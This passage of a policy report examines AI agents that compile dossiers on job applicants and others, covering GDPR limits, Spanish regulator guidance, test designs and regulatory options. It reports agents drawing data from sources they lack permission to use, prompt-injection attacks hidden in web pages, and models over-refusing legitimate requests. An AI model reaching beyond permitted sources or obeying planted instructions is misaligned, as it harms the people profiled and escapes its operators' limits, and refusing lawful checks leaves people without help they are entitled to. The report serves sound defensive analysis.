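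| A legal basis for each kind of source | The software opens only sources on an allowed list, which leaves out leaked files, data brokers, pages behind a login and personal accounts | Put an answer only on a barred page and check that the agent reports "not found" |
| Data minimisation | The agent stops when it has answered the questions or reached a fixed number of steps | Put every answer on the first page and count the pages it opens afterwards |
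| Protection of sensitive data and private life | Filters remove health, beliefs, home addresses and relatives before the agent takes notes, and check its conclusions again before it reports them | Plant clues to an illness and an address, then search the notes and logs as well as the report |
| Accuracy | Every claim carries its source, the date of the page and the date of the search, and inferences carry a label | Plant a namesake, a rumour and an outdated job, and see how the agent reports them |
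| Storage limitation | Each search has its own store, and the dossier and the log have separate deletion dates | Search every system for the name the day after each date |
| Duty to inform | The software drafts a notice from the log and releases the dossier only with a date for sending it | Compare the notice with the sources in the log |
| Limits on automated decisions | The software hides any score until a reviewer has read the application and recorded a view | Insert some wrong scores and count how many the reviewers change |

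The other limits depend on the list of questions, because the agent can't stop at the right point unless the recruiter has specified what she needs. The AEPD recommends a standard procedure for writing instructions to an agent, with a form whose fields the software checks. A recruiter using such a form cannot type "tell me about her", but she could still enter a broad question such as "Is she reliable?" A vendor could prevent this by offering a menu of questions about licences, degrees and previous employers, which would cover most ordinary hiring checks.

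Wherever possible, these limits belong in ordinary program code, not in the instructions to the language model. A model told to use only the licensing register may comply nearly every time, but a program that opens pages can reject every other address without exception. This matters because, according to *GapLeak* (2026), a study of agents that use websites on someone's behalf, an agent that lacks information for a form tends to take it from a source it can reach but has no permission to use, rather than leave the field blank and risk failing the task. Agents do this because developers build them to reach goals. An agent that cannot confirm a job on the applicant's professional profile has the same reason to try her Facebook page.

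OpenAI says it takes steps to keep sites that mainly aggregate personal or sensitive information out of its training data. A search tool could use a list of barred sources to exclude the same kind of site.

Code is less useful for preventing inference. Paleka and colleagues' agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain. The address was not written on any page, so a filter that deletes home addresses would have let the domain through. A designer could have a second model check the agent's conclusions for private details, but it will miss some. It is safer to limit what the agent can read. If it can open only a licensing register and one professional profile, it will probably never see the family's email domain.

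Deleting the dossier on schedule achieves little if the log contains the full text of every page, because anyone with the log can rebuild the dossier. The AEPD suggests that a component such as the language model should record only where a request came from and what type it was. The controller then keeps the contents in a single log with its own rules. For a hiring check, that log needs the address and date of each page and the sentence that supports each claim, but not the rest of the page.

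### Borrowing tests from other agents

Researchers have recently built tests for other kinds of agents that an employer or vendor could adapt.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether agents stay within their task over many steps. In one example, an agent has to create a poll for scheduling a meeting. It also has a tool that fetches the names, email addresses and profiles of everyone who has voted, which it does not need for the task. A similar test for hiring would ask an agent to confirm a candidate's licence, give it a working tool for searching social media, and check whether it uses the tool.

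To test the limit on sources, a designer could start from *ScrapeBench* (2026), which evaluates whether web-scraping agents comply with the law. It compares them with 180 people who read websites' terms and their robots.txt files, which tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. The comparison matters because an agent that makes mistakes about terms of use may still make fewer than a hurried recruiter.

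*LaunderBench* (2026) tests accuracy by checking whether agents assert only what their sources support. It has 1,575 questions across 250 fictional worlds, each with five to seven agents who know different things. Almost every world includes a distorted rumour, and about a fifth of the agents know nothing relevant and should decline to answer. An agent fails if it states a rumour as fact or makes a claim without evidence. These mistakes can lead to false accusations in a dossier, and they are easier to catch with fictional characters than with real applicants.

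An agent that passes its tests may fail them after its vendor replaces the underlying model. The AEPD therefore recommends "golden tests", a fixed set of cases whose correct results are already known. It also advises controllers to decide for themselves when to deploy an update, and to keep a way to return to the earlier version.

### The Spanish guide's technical measures

The AEPD's guide covers agents in general, with examples such as travel bookings, customer service and automatic email replies. Some of its measures protect the people whose data an agent handles, while others mainly protect the organisation from attackers. CIANum's French note of July 2026, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*, is less relevant to dossiers because it covers the data of the agents' own users.

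**Permitted-tool lists** protect the subject of a dossier more than any other limit. The controller keeps a catalogue of approved services and gives each kind of task only the tools and data it needs. In the AEPD's example, an agent that answers questions about regulations needs no web access if it has an up-to-date compilation of them. The catalogue also prevents an agent from calling a service the model has made up.

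**Filters between steps** inspect the data that passes from one stage of the agent's work to the next, and can remove what the next stage does not need. They can also raise an alarm if the agent handles sensitive data without a reason, or if a web page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent (prompt injection).

**Divided memory** keeps information from different tasks, cases and users apart. This prevents a mistake about a person in one client's search from being repeated in the next client's. It is also a security measure. The AEPD describes a customer service agent with a single shared memory, from which one customer could extract details about another.

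Step limits and circuit breakers interrupt an agent that gets stuck in a loop, departs from its goal or starts collecting data in bulk. They reduce the size of a dossier but don't control what goes into it. An agent limited to ten steps could still use all ten to research the applicant's family.

The **rule of 2** is almost entirely about security. It comes from 2021 work on web browsers, and others later adapted it for agents. Without supervision, an agent may do at most two of these three things: process input that nobody has checked, access sensitive information, and act automatically. Suppose a recruiter's agent reads applicants' websites, can open the personnel system and sends emails by itself. An applicant could hide an instruction on her website that makes the agent email her the other applicants' files. If the recruiter has to approve every email, the attack should fail.

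An agent can follow the rule of 2 and still write an unlawful dossier. If it reads the open web, collects facts about the engineer's illness and her father's disappearance, and only gives the recruiter a report, it takes no automatic action of the kind the rule is meant to prevent. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum focused on cybersecurity and adds that data protection also requires complete, current input and as little personal data as possible.

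The AEPD gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list, which names all the other guests, or ask the organiser about that one person. The AEPD points out that a human assistant faces the same choice, so how much data is collected depends on the instructions. A well-designed agent may even collect less than a person would.

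The guide also sets a higher standard for human review than a simple approval button. The reviewer needs authority, competence, freedom from pressure, the necessary information and enough time for each case. For decisions that greatly affect people, the AEPD suggests that two people check separately.

### One applicant, two agents

In this invented example, Ms Adler, a structural engineer, is one of three finalists for a job inspecting bridges. The employer checks her twice, first with an unrestricted agent and then with one that has the limits described above.

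| | Unrestricted agent | Restricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Find out whether she is right for us" | Does she hold a current licence? Did she work for the two firms on her CV on the dates given? |
| Pages opened | 71 | 3 |
| Licence | Current | Current, according to the official register on 9 November |
| Previous jobs | Reports both as confirmed, because a website that copies CVs repeats the dates | Confirms one, finds a difference of a year in the other and suggests asking her |
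| Other findings | Her street, her brother's bankruptcy, a probable pregnancy and a warning from the licensing body | None |
| Mistakes | Attributes a namesake's drink-driving conviction to her | None |
| Score | 61 out of 100 | None |
| After the search | Keeps everything, with no deletion date | Drafts a notice that names the three sources, and deletes the file four weeks after the employer fills the post |

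The unrestricted agent has created several legal problems for the employer. Its guess that Ms Adler is pregnant is health data even if it is wrong, the conviction falls under Article 10, and nobody can tell whether either lowered the score of 61. The employer would also have to tell her about all of this in its notice. The restricted agent's file is so short that she could check it in a minute, and the employer could explain every line.

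But the restricted agent missed the warning, which is relevant to a bridge inspector's job. The warning appeared in the licensing body's list of disciplinary decisions, and the employer had not thought to ask about discipline. The employer should keep the limits, but it can add a question about discipline and the licensing body's list to the approved form, tell all three finalists, and run the check again for each of them. The quality of a fixed list of questions depends on who writes it, so for jobs that affect public safety an employer should have a specialist review it.

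### Defences that researchers have tested

The limits above help an employer that wants to comply, but they do not stop someone who builds an agent without them. Chen and colleagues therefore tested what model vendors and the people under investigation could do against such an agent.

To test a defence for vendors, Chen and colleagues wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request, telling the model to refuse privacy-related tasks. They then ran four stages of their agent's work, from grading search results to reasoning about the notes, on four models, with between 389 and 586 requests at each stage. The prompt blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of stage and model. The exception was GPT-4o at the reasoning stage, where it blocked 6.88%, or about 35 of 510 requests. This count was generous, because it included garbled output as well as refusals.

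One proposed explanation for the failure is the procedural wording of the agent's requests. A newer model or a better prompt might do more, but vendors should not expect one paragraph of instructions alone to stop much.

Individuals did no better in another test, in which Chen and colleagues added text to personal web pages that told the model to ignore its earlier context, planted invented facts, or did both. Only two of the 12 combinations of text and model had any effect, each with a success rate of 0.23%, and using both methods together never worked. This agrees with the test in which false clues barely slowed the agent that Paleka and colleagues built. It also gives employers some reassurance, since an applicant who hides "give me full marks" on her website might fail too, although the tests covered only a few wordings.

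Universities, employers and other publishers control many of the pages an agent relies on. Chen and colleagues propose that these publishers stop linking people's profiles automatically, use initials in award announcements where possible, and remove hidden data from files. They did not test these measures, but they found some evidence that the last one is needed. Of 49 PDF files their agent collected, 15 revealed the author and the software that produced them. Seven of 49 images still carried hidden details such as the creator, the camera model and in some cases the location.

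Deleting the source pages worked better. Chen and colleagues ran their agent on 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations, who checked the results. The agent found an average of 68 valid facts in about six minutes, and three-quarters of the volunteers discovered information that others had published without their consent. The researchers used the agent's list of sources to help several volunteers write specific erasure requests. The publishers and platforms removed the original pages, and the copies disappeared too. Chen and colleagues do not report how many requests failed. All 30 volunteers still felt that the information was out of their control.

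### What model developers forbid

Developers also limit profiling through their terms of use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The policy forbids customers to compile dossiers on people, or to unmask anonymous accounts, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". It also forbids them to track people's online activities without consent, or to rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour unless those people consent or are notified.

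The insurer that profiles its claims handlers every quarter would almost certainly break the rule on tracking, but it is less clear whether a recruiter who orders a single dossier would. Anthropic bans building profiles for sale without the person's awareness and agreement only when the profile furthers another use that its policy prohibits, so selling or ordering an ordinary hiring dossier is not automatically a breach. Scoring an engineer's reliability probably counts as rating her trustworthiness, while scoring her published code probably doesn't.

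Another clause may matter more, because it prohibits violating people's rights under applicable privacy laws. In Europe, a dossier that fails the legitimate-interest test would breach Anthropic's terms as well as the GDPR. Anthropic can suspend a customer much faster than an authority can finish an investigation. But it would first have to know that the dossier was unlawful, and it normally does not see the employer's assessment.

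Anthropic describes high-risk uses as those that can affect people's livelihoods, among other things. For these uses, it requires a qualified person to review the AI's recommendation and have the authority to change it, and the customer to tell the person concerned that AI was involved. Its rules on tracking allow for journalism and for screening that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account.

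OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists a ban on helping with mass surveillance among the company's red lines. OpenAI acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk. It also explains that when another company builds a product on its models, the model cannot detect whether a separate person is using that product. A rule that depends on who is asking and why is therefore hard for the model to apply.

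### Why refusal is not enough

The request "Find out where Anna Berg works now" could come from a former employer enforcing a non-compete clause or from a violent ex-partner she has left. Either could add a believable explanation. Asking about the purpose may discourage a few careless users, but the model can't check the answer.

Refusal also fails when an agent splits the search for Anna Berg into harmless-looking requests, as Chen and colleagues' agent does. A model can recognise the investigation only if it receives the requests together, and an agent can send them separately or to different companies' models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer does not have to pass any vendor's checks.

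A vendor can look at a whole account instead of single requests. If a customer's agent sends 300 requests about one woman in an hour, and does the same every Friday, the vendor could ask the customer to explain. Anthropic says it monitors for violations and may restrict or close accounts. But to notice the pattern, the vendor must keep a record of who its customers look up, which conflicts with the AEPD's advice to log as little as possible in the model. Keeping these records for only a short time would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

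Models can also refuse too much. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to profile computer scientists who had agreed to be profiled. The same refusal would stop people from finding out what an agent can discover about them, the first step towards having it erased. It would also hinder a journalist investigating a minister or a tenant checking a landlord. A recruiter whose approved tool refuses to confirm a licence may use a personal account instead, where none of the employer's limits apply.

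A model that refuses requests about named private individuals can turn away many more people with acceptable reasons than stalkers. Suppose, hypothetically, that a vendor receives 10,000 such requests a day, 20 of them from stalkers. If the model refuses 90% of the stalkers' requests and 30% of the others, it stops 18 stalkers and turns away 2,994 people with an acceptable reason, or about 166 for each stalker. Refusing them may still be worthwhile if the 18 stalkers would have found someone's home, but not if most of them wanted a job title that they could find with a search engine.

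Designers can reduce this drawback by having agents refuse to find particular kinds of information instead of refusing every request about a person. Few people with a legitimate task need an agent to work out a private individual's home address, daily routine or hidden account. Refusing those requests by default would hardly affect employers, and the few people with a lawful need, such as a solicitor who has to serve court papers, could use a service that checks who they are.

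## What rules should regulators and lawmakers adopt?

Limits built into software do not stop a vendor that leaves them out or a stalker who runs a model at home. Proposals for dealing with them range from enforcing the GDPR more strictly to banning some kinds of dossier. Any of these proposals has to allow for the reporters, banks and worried private people who also compile files on individuals.

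### Files that a rule should spare

A ban on compiling files about people's homes and relatives would protect job applicants, but it would also protect corrupt ministers. A reporter who suspects a minister of taking bribes will look for a villa in his sister-in-law's name or a company run by an old schoolfriend. An employer could almost never justify the same searches on a job applicant.

Banks have to do similar work. EU anti-money-laundering rules require them to make extra checks on politicians, their families and their known close associates. Sanctions law forbids them to deal with companies that a sanctioned person secretly controls. An agent can trace such links cheaply, and can clear customers who only share a name with someone on a watchlist.

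Someone about to meet a stranger from a dating site may want to know whether he has a history of violence. In Europe the household exemption will usually cover her search, but not the vendor or the search engine she relies on. A new duty that applies only to those companies could still take away her tool.

An exemption for useful files has to work from the day the restriction starts. In November 2022 the CJEU struck down an EU rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to the general public, because it exposed too much of the owners' private lives. Within days Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to everyone. The court had accepted that the press and anti-corruption groups had a legitimate interest in the information, but neither country had a procedure ready for giving them access. A 2024 directive now requires EU countries to give these groups access.

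### Enforcing the law that already exists

The GDPR already forbids most open-ended dossiers on applicants and employees. It also protects reporters through its exemptions for journalism and banks through the legal obligation ground. A lawmaker could reasonably conclude that Europe needs more inspectors but no new rules. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) similarly defends the existing rules and urges legislators to reject the Commission's pending amendments entirely.

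But more money alone would mostly fund more slow cases that begin with a complaint, which seldom uncover secret files. Authorities could look for these files by buying dossiers themselves. For example, an authority could recruit ten volunteers and order a dossier on each from 20 vendors. At about $100 each, the average cost of the dossiers that Paleka and colleagues produced, the 200 dossiers would cost about $20,000, less than a tenth of KASPR's fine. The authority could then count how many vendors told the volunteers about the dossiers and how many reported a relative's illness.

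Test purchases would miss employers that run their own agents, so authorities would also have to question employers. When the British regulator did so for its *Recruitment Rewired* report, it found that many organisations that claimed to have humans review automated hiring decisions did so inconsistently or superficially, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI Code of Practice on the horizon* (2026). Applicants did not know that software was deciding, so their complaints would probably not have revealed the poor reviews.

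Stronger enforcement can also hinder useful dossiers if a government puts pressure on the data protection authority. In November 2018 the Romanian authority asked reporters at RISE Project where they had obtained personal data, and warned them of fines of up to €20 million, after they published documents linking the leader of the governing party to a road-building company. Extra money for an authority would need to come with guarantees of its independence.

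### The Digital Omnibus

The law that authorities enforce may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that it expects to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The amendments to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but those to the GDPR are still pending. *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, describes them as technical and meant to preserve the same standard of protection. noyb called them "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", according to Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*.

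Four of the proposed changes bear on dossiers.

**The definition of personal data.** Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal data for a company that had no realistic means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient did. This would change little for the dossier itself, which names its subject, but it could matter a great deal for the raw material. A broker selling forum posts or location trails without names could argue that the GDPR did not apply to it, even though its customer's agent could identify the people within minutes.

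The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change in a joint opinion. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The effect might be smaller than he fears, since Lermen and colleagues identified accounts for between $1 and $4 each, and a broker could hardly claim that it couldn't afford this method. But an authority would have to prove in every case that the broker could afford it, and the present definition gives the authority a stronger starting position.

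**Legitimate interest for AI.** A new Article 88c would confirm that a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. A dossier vendor could argue that running an agent is "operating" one, but this would help it little, because the Commission's text keeps the balancing test and gives people an unconditional right to object. The two European bodies supported the article on condition that legislators add safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026), while the member states opposed it in a draft of April 2026. By October the member states supported a version for AI training, which noyb reads as also covering the use of AI products.

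The Commission would excuse some small businesses from informing people whose data they collect directly, such as a craftsman's customers. That exception would not help a firm whose agent collects data from the web, because a different article governs such data. The change to access requests is more serious, and may be the part of the package that most helps companies keep dossiers secret. A company could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them in order to sue the dentist. A rejected job applicant who asks for her dossier often has a discrimination claim in mind, so an employer could call her request abusive and withhold the file.

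**Automated decisions.** Today a firm relying on the contract exception must show that automation is necessary for the contract. The Commission's text would let it use the exception even if a human could have made the decision. That would make it much easier to reject the applicant who scored 42 without reading his application. The member states' first draft removed this change, and White's account of their final position does not mention it being restored.

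The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the governments agreed on that position on 21 October 2026. White reports that it keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes. It also allows some use of sensitive data for AI training and biometric verification. The Parliament appears not to have settled its own position yet, which it must do before negotiating with the Council. The GDPR therefore applies unamended in December 2026.

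Some critics of the compromise want more protection and others want less. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects AI training to gain at the expense of data protection. The Swedish business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, thinks that governments are retreating from simplification (*Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*). Truth on the Market objects in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that an earlier Council draft shortened the law but left more of its interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had prompted the reform. That complaint has some merit for dossiers, because a bank or personnel department that wants to obey the law needs to know in advance what it may do, and the balancing test gives it only a rough idea.

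### Guidance, and the British code

The EDPB could reduce that uncertainty without new legislation. Its draft on scraping leaves out brokers who collect data to supply others, so most dossier vendors have no guideline written for them. In a guideline on agents and data brokers, the EDPB could settle whether a vendor that searches for someone once is monitoring them, when a vendor shares responsibility with its client, and how specific the questions must be before an agent starts.

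Guidance does not bind courts, and vendors that ignore the GDPR will ignore guidance on it too, so it helps careful firms more than it restrains careless ones. For people who fear overreach, the worked examples would be the most important part. If the EDPB explained the conditions under which a sanctions check, a licence check and a reporter's file are lawful, cautious lawyers would have less reason to forbid them. A guideline with only unlawful examples would probably do harm.

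The United Kingdom is going further by requiring the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, under regulations in force since 12 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). British courts must take the code into account where it is relevant, although breaking it is not by itself unlawful. Burges Salmon expected the code before the end of the year, but Reed Smith found no timetable even for a draft. In August, Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) still described it as in preparation, and no draft appears to have followed. The ICO has also promised separate guidance on AI agents in its plan for the year to spring 2027 (ICO, 2026).

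A separate consultation on automated decisions, which ran from 31 March to 29 May, indicates the likely approach. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) reports that the ICO describes the new British rule as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The code would help applicants most if it required employers to tell them in the rejection that an agent had researched or scored them. It could also set out what a genuine human review involves, since many employers seem to get that wrong.

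None of this would trouble a stalker. It might well improve the behaviour of large employers, who have legal departments that read codes.

### A register and a single request

California lets people send one deletion request to every registered data broker. Europe has no equivalent, and no EU institution appears to have proposed one, although there is pressure to act against brokers. *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU* (Dachwitz and Meineck, 2025) showed that commercial data sets with 278 million locations could help someone spy on the EU and NATO. Members of the European Parliament called for action, and the Commission expressed concern.

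A European register of objections would have to work for vendors that compile dossiers to order and keep no files. Every service that sells dossiers on named people would register and check each order against a list of people who had objected. People could then object once, before anyone had researched them, instead of having to find each vendor. Article 21 of the GDPR offers a starting point, because it already lets people object by automated means when they use online services.

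A register of people who object to being profiled would have three problems. Corrupt officials and sanctioned businessmen would be among the first to sign up. The register would be sensitive, since many of the people on it would be hiding from someone, and even if it stored email addresses as scrambled codes, a vendor that can check an address against them would learn whether its owner has objected. It also would not stop an employer or a stalker who runs an agent directly.

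Lawmakers could address the first problem by excluding journalism and legally required checks, though a vendor that serves both reporters and recruiters would have to verify which customer it was serving. To address the second, the authority could keep the list itself, answer queries one at a time and limit how many each vendor may send. Vendors could also return the same neutral message for every search they cannot complete, so that a refusal did not reveal an objection. A register cannot solve the third problem. The register's value depends on how many people buy dossiers and how many make their own, and cheap agents will probably increase the share who make their own.

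### Duties on search and model providers

A stalker who runs his own agent still usually needs a search engine and a language model, and relatively few companies supply good ones. According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as a serious misuse and to test models for it before release, much as they test for skill at cyberattacks. Fight for the Future (2026), an American campaign group, wants large technology companies to put privacy first when they develop agents.

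Courts may impose some responsibility without waiting for legislation. The regional court in Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt, the court reasoned that the summary, unlike a list of links, is Google's own content. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that none of the linked pages contained. A dossier that attributes a namesake's conviction to an applicant contains the same kind of mistake, and its vendor might also be unable to blame the sources.

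That ruling is provisional and concerned false statements about companies. It would not help the volunteer whose dossier correctly revealed an affair. Liability for errors might also lead providers to avoid saying anything bad about anyone, and then a tenant could not learn of a landlord's fraud conviction.

Requiring providers to test their models and publish the results carries less risk of overreach than requiring refusals. A provider could give each new model the same agent software and the names of 100 consenting volunteers, then report how many home addresses and hidden accounts the model found. It would also report how often the model refused a fixed set of acceptable requests, such as confirming a licence. Customers, regulators and journalists could then compare models on both measures.

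Such tests need a capable profiling agent, which is dangerous. Paleka and colleagues withheld the details of their agent for this reason, so a regulator or a public testing body might have to hold the software and run the tests. Developers of open-weight models could have their models tested too, but once they release a model they cannot withdraw it or stop others from removing its safeguards.

### Banning some dossiers outright

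Some files may be harmful enough to ban outright, without weighing interests in each case, as the EU already does with social scoring. Files on what private people say about politics are an obvious candidate, because people who expect an employer or official to read every old post will post less. A ban would also be easier to understand than Article 9 of the GDPR and its exceptions.

A broad ban would be a mistake, however. Newspapers keep records of what ministers have promised, campaigners publish politicians' votes, and researchers study extremist networks. Even the French authority that fined Monsanto accepted that a company may keep some lists of public figures.

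The ban would have to be narrower. It could forbid anyone to use private individuals' political speech to score or select them for a job, a home, insurance or a public service. That would cover an employer who asks an agent which applicants have joined protests, but not journalism or research. The line between private individuals and public figures would still be hard to draw. A nurse whose post about her hospital reaches a million readers has taken part in public debate, but she probably did not mean to become a public figure. A sensible rule would still treat her as private for everything except that post.

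A ban also does little about files that nobody admits to having. An employer who reads a dossier on an applicant's politics and then rejects them for "lack of fit" would be no easier to catch under a ban than under existing law.

### Limiting governments as well as firms

Paleka and colleagues warn that, without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. A government can refuse someone entry, detain them or deport them, which is more serious than a recruiter refusing them a job. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, so the rules on that ground do not restrain them there. In the EU the police come under a separate directive, and national security lies outside EU law.

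In Britain, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) concludes that intelligence agencies are probably using AI for profiling, among other things, and that the law can exempt them from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. In the United States, Ball's *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) describes how federal agencies could identify protesters with data that they buy legally. A protester who once linked a TikTok account to a shop for a discount may have supplied the link between that account and their identity. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require a warrant for many such purchases, but it died in the Senate.

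Switzerland has a milder form of the problem. Netzwoche's *Studie fordert klare Regeln für staatliches Social Scoring* (2026) reports on a study for TA-Swiss, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment, which finds that authorities already classify and profile people in several areas of administration. One system, which the migration authority tested, uses asylum seekers' language skills, origin, age and sex to predict in which canton they are most likely to find work. Many of them might welcome this, but Johan Rochel, a co-author of the study, is more worried that pilot projects will gradually make scoring a normal way of steering behaviour. The study recommends a democratic debate before authorities introduce far-reaching systems, a ban on certain forms of state surveillance, and human control over automated decisions.

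Police and security services reply that they must trace missing people, sanctions evaders and violent suspects, often secretly and quickly. Most countries require a warrant or similar authorisation for wiretaps, with exceptions for emergencies. Lawmakers could require the same before an official orders a full dossier on a named person, along with a log that independent auditors can inspect. An officer who looks up one address would not need a warrant. The rule would also help reporters protect their sources, since an agent that can uncover a minister's hidden company can also identify the civil servant who told a newspaper about it.

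### How to tell whether a rule works

Transparency alone has a poor record. A US law requires federal agencies to report on their data mining, but an expert named Marcum told CyberScoop that it "hasn't had any measurable effect" on the risks of combining data. He thinks only comprehensive reform by Congress could stop the government from expanding its data collection and analysis. Lawmakers who adopt any of these options should therefore decide in advance what to measure, including the damage to useful files.

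| Rule | Sign that it works | Sign that it goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| More enforcement | In repeated test purchases, more vendors tell the volunteers about their dossiers | Authorities ask reporters for their sources |
| Guidance or a code | Reviewers correct more of the wrong scores that testers plant | Employers stop checking essential licences |
| Register with a single request | Vendors refuse orders on volunteers who have objected | Banks miss sanctioned people who have signed up |
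| Testing duties for providers | New models find fewer volunteers' home addresses | New models refuse more acceptable requests |
| Ban on political scoring of private people | Inspectors find fewer such scores in hiring records | Publishers take down records of politicians' votes |
| Warrants for government dossiers | Auditors can match every full dossier to an authorisation | Police take longer to find missing people |

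These figures mean little without earlier ones for comparison, which authorities could start collecting now. If a data protection authority ordered its 200 test dossiers in early 2027 and repeated this every year, it would know whether vendors changed their behaviour after a new rule or were already changing it. It would also learn how quickly the dossiers were becoming cheaper and more intrusive.
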